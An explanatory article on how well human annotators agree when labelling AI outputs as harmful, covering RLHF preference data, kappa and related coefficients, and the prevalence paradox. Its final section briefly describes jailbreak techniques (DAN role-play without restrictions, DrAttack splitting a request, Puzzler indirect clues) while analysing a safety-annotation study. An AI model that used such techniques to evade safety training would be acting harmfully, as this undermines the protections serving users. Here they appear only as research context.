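# What low annotator agreement implies for the ceiling of harmlessness training data

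## What is harmlessness training data, and how is agreement on it measured?

Harmlessness training data consists of judgements about which outputs of an AI system are harmful. Companies that build chat assistants use it to steer a language model away from, for example, producing abuse or helping someone plan a robbery. Paid workers have supplied much of it, and they often disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the company's crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time, in a check on data that mixed choices about helpfulness with choices about harm. Whether such figures limit how harmless a model can become, as many people believe, depends on what they measure and how training uses the labels.

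### From a judgement to a training signal

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a language model and try to provoke it into harmful replies, an exercise known as red-teaming. At each turn, the model offered two responses, the worker picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Each pick produced a harmlessness comparison, a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt is less harmful. The main batch contained 42,000 comparisons.

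Anthropic mostly left the meaning of "harmful" to the workers' own intuitions, and roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Workers marked how strongly they preferred one response. The researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, so the dataset excludes ties, where a rater sees no difference in harm.

The next step is to train a preference model, also called a reward model. It takes a prompt and a response as input and gives a single number as output, and training adjusts those numbers until the gap between two responses predicts which one people chose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, write in this form:

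P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. The formula doesn't require raters to be unanimous. If people choose A over B 73% of the time in a certain type of pair, the best-fitting gap is one point, which reflects how raters split as well as which response most of them preferred.

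The last step is to train the assistant with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model towards outputs with higher reward. The assistant writes responses to prompts, and the preference model's score for each response is the reward. Bai and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. At this stage, individual workers' labels affect the assistant only through the preference model's scores.

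The way this data is produced has changed since 2022. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic explained that its model Claude now ranks possible responses using a written statement of values, and that the company can train later models on those rankings. Anthropic still uses crowdworkers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Researchers also use human labels to check AI judges that supply the reward. For *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a test of such judges, two annotators independently labelled 200 responses. They disagreed on 29, and one designated annotator's label was used for all of those.

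### Comparisons and harm labels

Those two annotators were giving harm labels, which rate a single response as harmful or safe, or place it on a severity scale. A comparison ranks two responses without rating how harmful either one is, so someone who finds A less harmful than B may think both are fine or both are dangerous.

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, collected both kinds. Their workers marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt by harmlessness. The researchers trained a single "cost model" on all of these labels. They treated each harm label as one more comparison, against an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful that has a cost of zero. Harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below. Because the scale had a fixed zero, the researchers could then train the assistant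 to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a threshold.

A later paper, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), objects to this mixture. Six responses to one prompt yield six harm labels but fifteen comparisons, so the comparisons dominate training. A comparison also pushes up the cost of one response even when both are harmless.

Raters agree much less on which of two responses is more harmless than on whether a response is safe. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an agreement rate of 81.68% for safe-or-harmful labels and 60.91% for harmlessness comparisons, in a dataset built with over 70 crowdworkers. Workers who ranked the responses could see the safety labels, and a rule required them to rank every safe response above every harmful one, so pairs with one of each should have caused little dispute. Most of the disagreement should therefore come from pairs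 where both responses were safe or both were harmful, and agreement on those pairs was probably below 60.91%.

A smaller experiment kept the people and the items the same and changed only the task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course work through 720 items from Anthropic's data. The annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses in each item. Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, but people disagreed about different items. The correlation between an item's disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The annotators were judging "quality", and half the items came from the helpfulness data, so the result bears on harm only indirectly. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that responses people find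 hard to label are also hard to compare.

### Observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

The percentages so far are all observed agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters each read 100 transcripts and call every one harmful or safe:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Rater A: safe | 7 | 45 | 52 |
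| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.85.

Some of that agreement would have occurred even if neither rater had read the items. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who choose at random between two categories agree on half the items, and with three categories they agree on a third. Raw percentages from different tasks are therefore hard to compare. The usual remedy is to estimate chance agreement, which is the agreement expected from raters whose labels are unrelated to the items, and correct for it.

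The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known way of doing so in 1960. Let each rater keep their own overall rate of "harmful" but hand the labels out blindly. Rater A uses "harmful" 48% of the time and rater B 47%, so both would land on "harmful" in 0.48 × 0.47 = 0.226 of cases. Both would land on "safe" in 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.276. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.50. Cohen's kappa is then

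kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is how much of it the raters achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think about disagreement. These two raters disagree on 15% of transcripts, which is 0.3 times the 50% expected from blind labelling, so kappa is 1 − 0.3, or 0.70. This does not mean that 70% of the labels are correct.

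Vanbelle and colleagues give a nearly identical hypothetical example from medicine, in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so observed agreement is again 0.85, and kappa is 0.69. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.38 to 1.00. For the 100 transcripts above, a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84, which is still wide.

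The gap between the *BeaverTails* agreement rates is also wider when measured by kappa. If the published rates are averages over pairs of raters, chance agreement is close to 0.5 for both kinds of label because the categories are nearly balanced, and rates of 82% and 61% become kappas of about 0.63 and 0.22. Where harm is rare, chance agreement is higher, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa. For example, the two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) agreed on 92.57% of items but had a kappa of 0.664.

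### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa handles exactly two raters and unordered categories. Harm datasets often have more than two raters, missing ratings, or a severity scale, which several other coefficients can handle.

Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among three or more raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree, so a four-to-one split among five raters counts as 0.6. It estimates chance agreement from how often the raters, pooled together, chose each category. Moons and Vandervieren (2025) describe this method in *Measuring agreement among several raters*.

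Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Treating the scale as ordered can change the result considerably. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale and left 41 of the 200 possible ratings blank. Alpha was 0.76 when the scale was treated as ordered and 0.48 when all mismatches counted equally.

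The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from raters and error. A rater who is harsher than the others by a constant amount lowers one version of the ICC but not another, so a gap between the two is a sign of systematic bias, according to Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*. Gwet's AC1 and AC2 have the same form as kappa but assume that little agreement is due to chance when one category dominates.

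### Reliability and validity

The tools for measuring agreement come largely from medicine and from content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and speeches. Both fields depend on human judgement and usually lack a trusted standard, which they would need to measure the accuracy of the labels. Krippendorff, in a guide to intercoder agreement for the software ATLAS.ti, observes that such standards are rarely available for coded data, and that where one exists there is little point in coding the data again. Analysts therefore measure whether other people would produce the same labels. Clinical researchers similarly compare repeated assessments, since a patient's true category is usually unknown. According to Artstein and Poesio, computational linguists adopted the practice in the late 1990s, after Jean Carletta recommended a coefficient that content analysts had long used.

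These coefficients measure reliability, which is whether another rater, working alone from the same instructions, would give the same label. Hayes and Krippendorff require all observers to share these instructions, but Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 largely used their own ideas of harm. Some of the disagreement in that dataset may therefore come from careful raters answering slightly different questions.

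Validity, unlike reliability, is about whether the label is right. Poor reliability is evidence of poor validity, because if each transcript has a right answer, one of the two raters must be wrong on each of the 15 where they disagreed. Good reliability is much weaker evidence of good validity. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong, and the same can happen with models. *Jev-as-a-Reward* includes ten responses that the safety judge under test had confidently passed but humans had labelled harmful. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one of the ten, and it was the same one. Either the models make the same mistakes or the human labels are wrong, and we can't tell which from an agreement coefficient.

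### Three limits

Low agreement on harm labels might imply a limit of three different kinds, and people often run them together.

One ceiling is on measured accuracy. The accuracy ceiling for a given kind of label is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach against those labels. Suppose rater A's labels serve as the test, and rater A makes some mistakes. A model that judged every transcript correctly would be marked wrong wherever rater A made a mistake, so a model that scores below 100% may be closer to the truth than its score suggests.

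Another ceiling is the limit on what a model can learn from the labels. Training uses thousands of labels, so random mistakes may largely cancel out, and the model can end up more accurate than the people who labelled its data. But if the mistakes are biased in one direction, for instance because most raters overlook the same kind of danger, the model will learn that bias.

The remaining question is whether there is one right answer to learn. Two people may disagree about a joke about religion because one of them was tired and misread it, or because they hold different views about what counts as harm. Adding raters would help correct for a misreading, but if the views differ, it would only give a more exact estimate of how many people hold each one.

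## How much do people agree about which AI outputs are harmful?

Raters who judge one item at a time against written rules usually agree on 80 to 90% of items. They agree less when they compare two responses or rely on their own idea of harm. In the few studies that directly measured agreement on harmlessness comparisons, two raters picked the same response about 61 to 67% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

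### Anthropic's first measurements

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers chose the same response as crowdworkers in about 63% of some 320 comparisons from their test set. A sample of that size gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 68%. If raters picked the two positions equally often, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.26.

It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement was about harm. The data behind the test set contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a sample with the same mix would include only about 100 comparisons about harm. With that mix, 63% overall agreement could mean that the two groups agreed on about 50% of the harmlessness comparisons, if they agreed on 69% of the helpfulness ones, or close to 70%, if they agreed on 60% of the helpfulness ones.

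The 63% also measures agreement between two different groups, so it doesn't show how often two crowdworkers would agree with each other. The crowdworkers had led the conversations and used their own definitions of harm. Anthropic selected its regular workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for how well their labels matched anyone else's. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor compared with similar projects, even though their dataset left out the weakest preferences.

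Bai and colleagues also compared the crowdworkers' and researchers' choices with those of their preference models. The models agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices they were trained to predict. But the largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One likely reason is that random mistakes in individual labels partly cancelled out in training. The difference was small, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

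A second Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), looked at harm separately from helpfulness. In it, 324 crowdworkers attacked language models in conversation, then rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad. The researchers then drew 1,000 transcripts at random, half from each of two models, and had three reviewers rate each one on the same scale.

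Fleiss's kappa for the four raters (the attacker and the three reviewers) was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, counting 3 and 4 as success. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete mismatch, so some of the disagreement on the full scale was between raters who nearly agreed.

Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised the two-category kappa from 0.49 to 0.55. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If 0.49 is roughly an average over those pairs, the kappa between an attacker and a reviewer was about 0.43. Attackers may have judged their own attempts by a different standard from people who only read the transcripts. Some disagreement may also reflect a lack of knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that crowdworkers had the expertise to judge outputs such as bomb-making instructions.

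These ratings measured how well the attacks worked, so they are evaluation data. The preference model learned from the attackers' harmlessness comparisons, and the kappas of 0.32 to 0.55 don't measure agreement on those comparisons.

### What the raters were choosing between

The responses in Anthropic's data were often hard to rank by harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of a pair. They judged 43.7% of them harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, such as by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 11.8%, the model had refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.

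If the crowdworkers chose correctly, both responses were harmful in about 44% of pairs. In those pairs, a worker had to decide whether, for example, a racial insult was worse than advice on stealing. Chehbouni and colleagues also found prompts unlikely to produce anything harmful, such as a question about what to write in alphabet soup.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had two annotators label each of 720 items from this data. When comparing responses, annotators could choose neither, and both made the same choice on 59% of items. On the five-point scale, they gave the same score 35.7% of the time, scores one point apart 36.3% of the time, and scores three or four points apart 9.8% of the time. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.40 for the choices.

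The researchers also compared each annotator's choices with the ranking implied by that annotator's own ratings. The two matched on 60% of items, almost the same as the 59% match between two different people. Outright reversals were less common within one person, at 12% of items compared with 19% between people. People may be inconsistent from one day to the next, or the two tasks may bring out different judgements. Dsouza and Kovatchev favour the second explanation. Either way, disagreement between two people doesn't by itself show that they hold different values.

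Quality judgements like these can be a poor guide to harm. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined more than 5,000 comparisons of medical answers in which clinicians picked the better answer and scored both on safety. In 46.0% of comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 4.0% it scored lower. Two raters who agree on which answer is better could therefore still disagree on which is safer.

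### Agreement under written rules

Several studies from 2026 gave raters explicit criteria and found much higher agreement. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, three pairs of annotators read 30 responses per pair and decided whether each response showed a specific violation from a scoring guide. Paired annotators agreed on 80 of the 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. The question was narrow, because they didn't have to decide which kinds of behaviour were harmful.

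In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals who knew mobile apps well judged the actions of AI agents that operate phones. They followed a safety protocol and chose from three labels: safe, unsafe, and a third for actions that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement (kappa) on 198 outputs was 0.69 to 0.85.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) shows that two annotators can agree on most labels in a large dataset. They reviewed requests and candidate answers and decided whether a system should allow, warn, send for review or refuse. They agreed on 23,787 of 27,819 labels, or 85.51%, which implies a kappa of about 0.75 given how often they agreed on each option. Of their 4,032 disagreements, 518 were between warning and review. In the rest, at least one annotator chose to allow or refuse. The researchers sent every disagreement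 to adjudication, so the 85.51% applies to the first round of labels, not the finished dataset.

In *PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, about 20 points higher than the rate at Anthropic. Crowdworkers agreed with the project's quality-control team 85.1% of the time. The highest rate, 88.2%, was between the project manager and the researchers. The dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, as well as comparisons. The table of agreement rates does not separate harm labels from comparisons.

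The workers' detailed handbook raised these numbers, but so did help from OpenAI's GPT-4. It labelled each item first, and the annotation screen showed its label and reasoning next to the response. Two people who both follow GPT-4's suggestion will agree even if the suggestion is wrong. Ji and colleagues added this help because human labels had been inconsistent even after extensive training.

The team also rejected batches with too many disputed labels. GPT-4 checked 20% of each batch and passed it only if at least 80% of the checked labels were acceptable. Workers had to redo batches that failed this check. Human inspectors then required at least 85% on a further sample, and researchers did a final check with a similar threshold. Agreement of around 85% after this filtering is partly a result of the acceptance rule, so it is weaker evidence of how often people would agree unaided.

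Agreement is lower on items that researchers select for their difficulty. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators rate how harmful users' prompts were on a four-point scale, using borderline cases chosen from the mistakes of a strong safety classifier. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotator, kappa was 0.55 after the scale was reduced to safe or harmful. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the original scale. The annotators labelled prompts rather than AI outputs, but the same selection effect would apply to outputs.

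### Harmlessness comparisons

Few studies report agreement on harmlessness comparisons, but *BeaverTails* reports 60.91%. Dai and colleagues, who followed a similar procedure, report 66.53% agreement on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. When workers had to combine the two into one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. The drop suggests that some disagreement in mixed data comes from how people weigh helpfulness against safety. This is another reason not to treat Anthropic's 63% as a measure of how much people agree about harm.

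In *SHARD*, a more recent and much smaller study, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) recruited three crowdworkers for each of 50 pairs of responses to sensitive prompts. The workers said which response was more harmless, or called it a tie. An AI judge matched the majority answer in 81.6% of cases, but this doesn't measure how much the workers agreed with each other. For helpfulness, Fleiss's kappa among the workers was 0.48. *SHARD* marks kappas above 0.4 with an asterisk, and harmlessness has none, so its kappa was apparently 0.4 or lower. Manoranjan and colleagues collected these labels only to check the judge, so they are evidence about evaluation.

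### The figures side by side

| Study | Judgement | Raters | Sample | Agreement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | More helpful or more harmful of two responses | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 320 comparisons | About 63% | Training |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack success, five points | Attacker and three reviewers | 1,000 transcripts | Fleiss's kappa 0.32 | Evaluation |
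| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack success, two categories | Attacker and three reviewers | Same | Fleiss's kappa 0.49 | Evaluation |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack success, two categories | Three reviewers | Same | Fleiss's kappa 0.55 | Evaluation |
| *BeaverTails* | Safe or harmful | Crowdworkers | Not given | 81.68% | Training |
| *BeaverTails* | Less harmful response | Crowdworkers | Not given | 60.91% | Training |
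| Dai and colleagues | Safety | Crowdworkers | Not given | 66.53% | Training |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Quality, five points | Two students per item | 1,440 responses | Weighted kappa 0.48 | Relabelled training data |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better response, or neither | Two students per item | 720 comparisons | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 | Relabelled training data |
| Ji and colleagues | Harm labels or comparisons, not separated | Crowdworkers and researchers | Not given | 83.8% | Training |
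| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response shows a named violation | Three pairs of annotators | 90 responses | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | Evaluation |
| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Safe, unsafe or failed action | Two professionals | 198 outputs | Kappa between 0.69 and 0.85 | Evaluation |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Safe or harmful prompt | Two or more annotators | 225 prompts | Kappa 0.55 | Training |
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Allow, warn, review or refuse | Two annotators | 27,819 labels | 85.51% | Training and evaluation |
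| Manoranjan and colleagues | More harmless response, or a tie | Three crowdworkers | 50 comparisons | Fleiss's kappa apparently 0.4 or lower | Evaluation |

These studies can't be ranked by their agreement percentages because the level of agreement expected by chance differs between them. Agreement was 63% at Anthropic and 59% among Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. But the students had three options, and given how often they used each one, chance agreement was about 36%, compared with 50% for the Anthropic comparisons. The students therefore agreed more beyond chance, with an unweighted kappa of about 0.36, compared with 0.26 at Anthropic.

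Kappa also depends on how many points the scale has. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, it rose from 0.32 on a five-point scale to 0.49 when the same ratings were grouped into fewer categories. Weighting can also raise kappa, because it gives partial credit for near misses. Dsouza and Kovatchev's 0.48, also on a five-point scale, includes that credit, while Ganguli and colleagues' 0.32 does not. Some researchers use other coefficients, such as Gwet's AC2, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports exact agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and AC2 for ratings of how harmful model outputs are.

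Agreement also depends on which items the raters see. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 9.8% of ratings that were three or four points apart, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70. Removing the largest disagreements was bound to raise kappa, and it did not make the annotators more reliable. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found that, without any filtering, agreement varied with the model whose outputs people were rating. Low agreement may therefore reflect difficult responses as much as unreliable raters.

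The raters also differ, from crowdworkers given no definition of harm to professionals with a protocol. No study in the table changed only the rules while keeping the raters, items and scale the same. Agreement was higher under written rules, which fits the idea that clear definitions help, but those studies also tended to use narrower questions, and one showed its raters an AI's answer first.

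## Why can raters agree on nearly everything and still score a low kappa?

Kappa can fall while agreement rises. Annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, labelled 1,440 responses. They agreed on 85.8% of labels for whether a response was safe (kappa 0.71), 90.8% for whether the model had refused (kappa 0.67), and 98.1% for which variety of Arabic it had used (kappa 0.42).

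Raters can agree on nearly everything and still score a low kappa when chance agreement is high. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement was about 0.50 for safety, 0.72 for refusals and 0.97 for the variety of Arabic. The Arabic figure was so high because nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. The annotators could therefore exceed chance by only about three percentage points on that task, and they exceeded it by a little over one.

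Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 1990, as the first of two paradoxes about kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate it with pairs of raters who each sort 100 items. Here are three of their examples, with "safe" and "harmful" in place of "yes" and "no":

| Both say safe | Both say harmful | They disagree | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
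|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

The first two pairs each disagree on 15 items. Chance alone would produce about 50 disagreements for the first pair but only 22 for the second, so the same 15 disagreements lower the second pair's kappa more than twice as much. The third pair agree on more items than either of the others, but they never flag the same item, and their kappa is slightly below zero.

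Switching to another kappa-like coefficient doesn't avoid the problem. Moons and Vandervieren note that it affects all of them, including those for several raters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the same warning about Krippendorff's alpha. It reports raw agreement alongside alpha because AI judges in some settings almost always answered "no" when asked if a response was a refusal.

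### The same raters at different levels of harm

These examples don't show whether the second pair of raters was less skilled than the first, so we need to hold skill fixed to isolate the effect of prevalence. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, does this by describing raters by their sensitivity, the share of truly harmful items they flag, and their specificity, the share of truly safe items they pass.

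Suppose two raters have the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), and that they err independently, so a mistake by one on a given item doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If p is the prevalence of harm, each rater flags this share of all items:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The probability that both raters flag the same item is p·Se² + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)², where the first term covers correct flags and the second covers false alarms. Raters who flagged items at random with the same flag rate, q, would both flag q² of the items. Subtracting q² from the first probability leaves p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)².

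The raters also both pass items more often than chance, by exactly the same amount, so observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by twice that quantity. Chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)², which leaves room for an improvement of 2q(1 − q). Dividing the actual improvement by the possible improvement gives

kappa = p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

Now take two fairly good raters, who catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 95% of safe ones:

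| Prevalence of harm | Share each rater flags | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Share of one rater's flags that the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 86% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 62% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 18% |

The raters' skill is the same in every row. A company would report a kappa of 0.72 if these raters labelled red-teaming transcripts, half of which were harmful, but only 0.13 if they labelled ordinary conversations in which 1% of responses were harmful.

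The last column shows that the drop in kappa is at least partly real. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, and the raters raise them on different items. A kappa of 0.13 correctly indicates that one rater's flag is weak evidence that the other would flag the same response, and it is misleading only as a measure of how good the raters are.

When 1% of responses are harmful, kappa depends almost entirely on specificity, the share of safe responses that raters pass. Raters who each catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 95% of safe ones have a kappa of 0.13. Catching every harmful response would raise it only to 0.16, while passing 99% of safe responses would raise it to 0.42, and passing 99.9% would raise it to 0.81. A very low kappa on rare harm may therefore mean only that each rater wrongly flags one safe response in twenty.

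Gwet's example uses raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Their observed agreement is 0.82 at every prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.64 when half the items are positive to 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%. Gwet accepts that a coefficient can vary with prevalence, but argues that it should stay high for accurate raters even when one category is rare. He proposed AC1 to replace kappa.

### Hard cases make raters err together

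Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, considers the assumption that raters err independently implausible when some cases are harder than others. Suppose two raters each catch 70% of harmful responses. If all the responses are equally hard, the share that both raters catch will be 49%. But if half are obvious, with a 90% chance of being caught, and half are subtle, with a 50% chance, that share rises to 53%, because the raters find the same responses difficult.

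Uebersax also worked through a model of diagnosis in which some cases are clear to everyone and raters guess on the rest. When half the positive cases and 80% of the negative ones were clear, kappa stayed between 0.62 and 0.69 as prevalence varied from 10% to 90%. Kappa never rose above 0.10 when raters instead erred independently, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 80%.

Part of that stability comes from how the raters guess. In the model, they call a doubtful case positive as often as positive cases occur in the sample, so they raise fewer false alarms as positives become rarer. People who label AI outputs may not adjust this way, especially if they have just spent weeks reading red-teaming transcripts. Uebersax concludes more broadly that many different combinations of rater behaviour and case difficulty can produce the same kappa, so we can't infer raters' accuracy from kappa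 without knowing how they reach their decisions.

### Dogs' eyes and hospital records

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a real example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the eyes of 60 dogs for an inherited abnormality, and their grades determined whether each dog was fit for breeding. Based on the left eyes, both examiners' grades meant "fit" for 52 dogs and "unfit" for one, and they disagreed on seven. The examiners agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18.

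The researchers then changed the counts so that the examiners agreed on "fit" for 27 dogs and "unfit" for 26, and still disagreed on seven. Agreement remained 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

The higher figure probably overstates the examiners' reliability, because the rebalancing assumes that they would agree on unfit dogs as readily as on fit ones. In the original data, they agreed on only one of the eight dogs that at least one examiner graded unfit. Kowalska and colleagues also calculate agreement separately for each category, which was 94% for "fit" and 22% for "unfit". The 22% matters most to anyone relying on these examinations to keep affected dogs from breeding.

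With so few unfit dogs, changing a single grade can also shift kappa a lot. Kappa would have been 0.35 if the examiners had agreed that one more of the disputed dogs was unfit, and about −0.05 if they had disagreed about the only dog they both graded unfit. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.02 to 0.38.

The results for right eyes show that a skewed sample doesn't always produce a low kappa. About 90% of those eyes were also in the "fit" category, but the examiners disagreed on only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91. In a balanced sample, the agreement rates of 88% for left eyes and 98% for right eyes would give kappas of 0.77 and 0.97. Skew greatly widened the gap between the two kappas, but the examiners also disagreed more often about left eyes.

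Hospital records show the same instability across many conditions. In *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?*, Hennessy, Quan and colleagues (2010) checked diagnoses that staff in Calgary had recorded using ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Two nurses reread patients' charts, looking for 32 conditions, and the researchers compared their findings with the codes on 1,292 discharge records. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1, and both extremes occurred in rare conditions. It was 0 for anaemia caused by blood loss in hospitals other than the main referral centre, and 1 for HIV in several groups, including records coded by part-time staff.

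The perfect score for HIV fits the formula. A coder is unlikely to record HIV for a patient who doesn't have it, so specificity is probably close to 100%. With no false positives, kappa for a rare condition is almost equal to sensitivity. Small numbers also help explain both extremes, since a few charts can determine the result when a condition is rare.

It is less clear how skewed a sample has to be before this matters. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, advise caution once one category exceeds 60% of items. Kowalska and colleagues found kappa fairly stable between prevalences of 25% and 75%. The worked case supports this wider range, because its raters, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, have a kappa between about 0.63 and 0.73 throughout it.

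Zec and colleagues also distinguish skew in the items from skew in the raters. They had three reviewers classify 57 clinical trials. On one question, agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04, because nearly all the trials randomised individual patients rather than whole communities. On another question, about trial design, Zec and colleagues thought the reviewers chose the usual design too often because they lacked the expertise to recognise the less common ones. Similarly, a low rate of "harmful" labels could mean that few responses are harmful or that raters are missing the harm, and kappa falls in both cases even though only the second is a problem with the labels.

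### A harm-labelling example

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge whether AI responses broke a published safety policy. The responses came from nine sets of prompts, most of which used techniques for getting around a model's safety training. DAN, or "Do Anything Now", tells the model to play a character with no restrictions. DrAttack splits a harmful request into parts and has the model put them back together. The annotators were unanimous on 92% of the DAN responses and 87% of the DrAttack responses, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.53 for DAN and 0.83 for DrAttack.

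We can check whether skew explains the reversal. When three people choose between two labels and aren't unanimous, they split two to one, so one of the three pairs still agrees. Observed agreement for DAN was therefore 0.92 + 0.08/3, or about 0.947. A kappa of 0.527 then implies chance agreement of 0.887, which is the value if 6% of labels were "harmful". For DrAttack, the same calculation gives a nearly even split between the two labels.

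The paper's results for AI safety classifiers also support this. They imply that most annotators judged 54 of the 100 DrAttack responses harmful, but only about four of the 100 DAN responses. The DAN figure is less certain because the paper's DAN results duplicate those for a different attack, so the figure comes from subtracting the other sets from an overall total.

If half the labels in each set had been "harmful" and the annotators had still been unanimous as often, kappa would have been 0.89 for DAN and 0.83 for DrAttack. So the skew in labels fully accounts for the reversal. As with the dogs, though, the annotators might not have agreed so often if the DAN set had contained more harmful items.

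A third set, Puzzler, shows the risk of comparing kappas without looking at raw agreement. Puzzler uses indirect clues to lead a model towards a harmful answer. Its kappa was 0.48, close to DAN's 0.53, and Suleymanov and colleagues describe both as "moderate". But the annotators disagreed about harmfulness on 36 of the 100 Puzzler responses and on only eight of the DAN responses. DAN's kappa was still moderate because there were few harmful responses on which they could agree.

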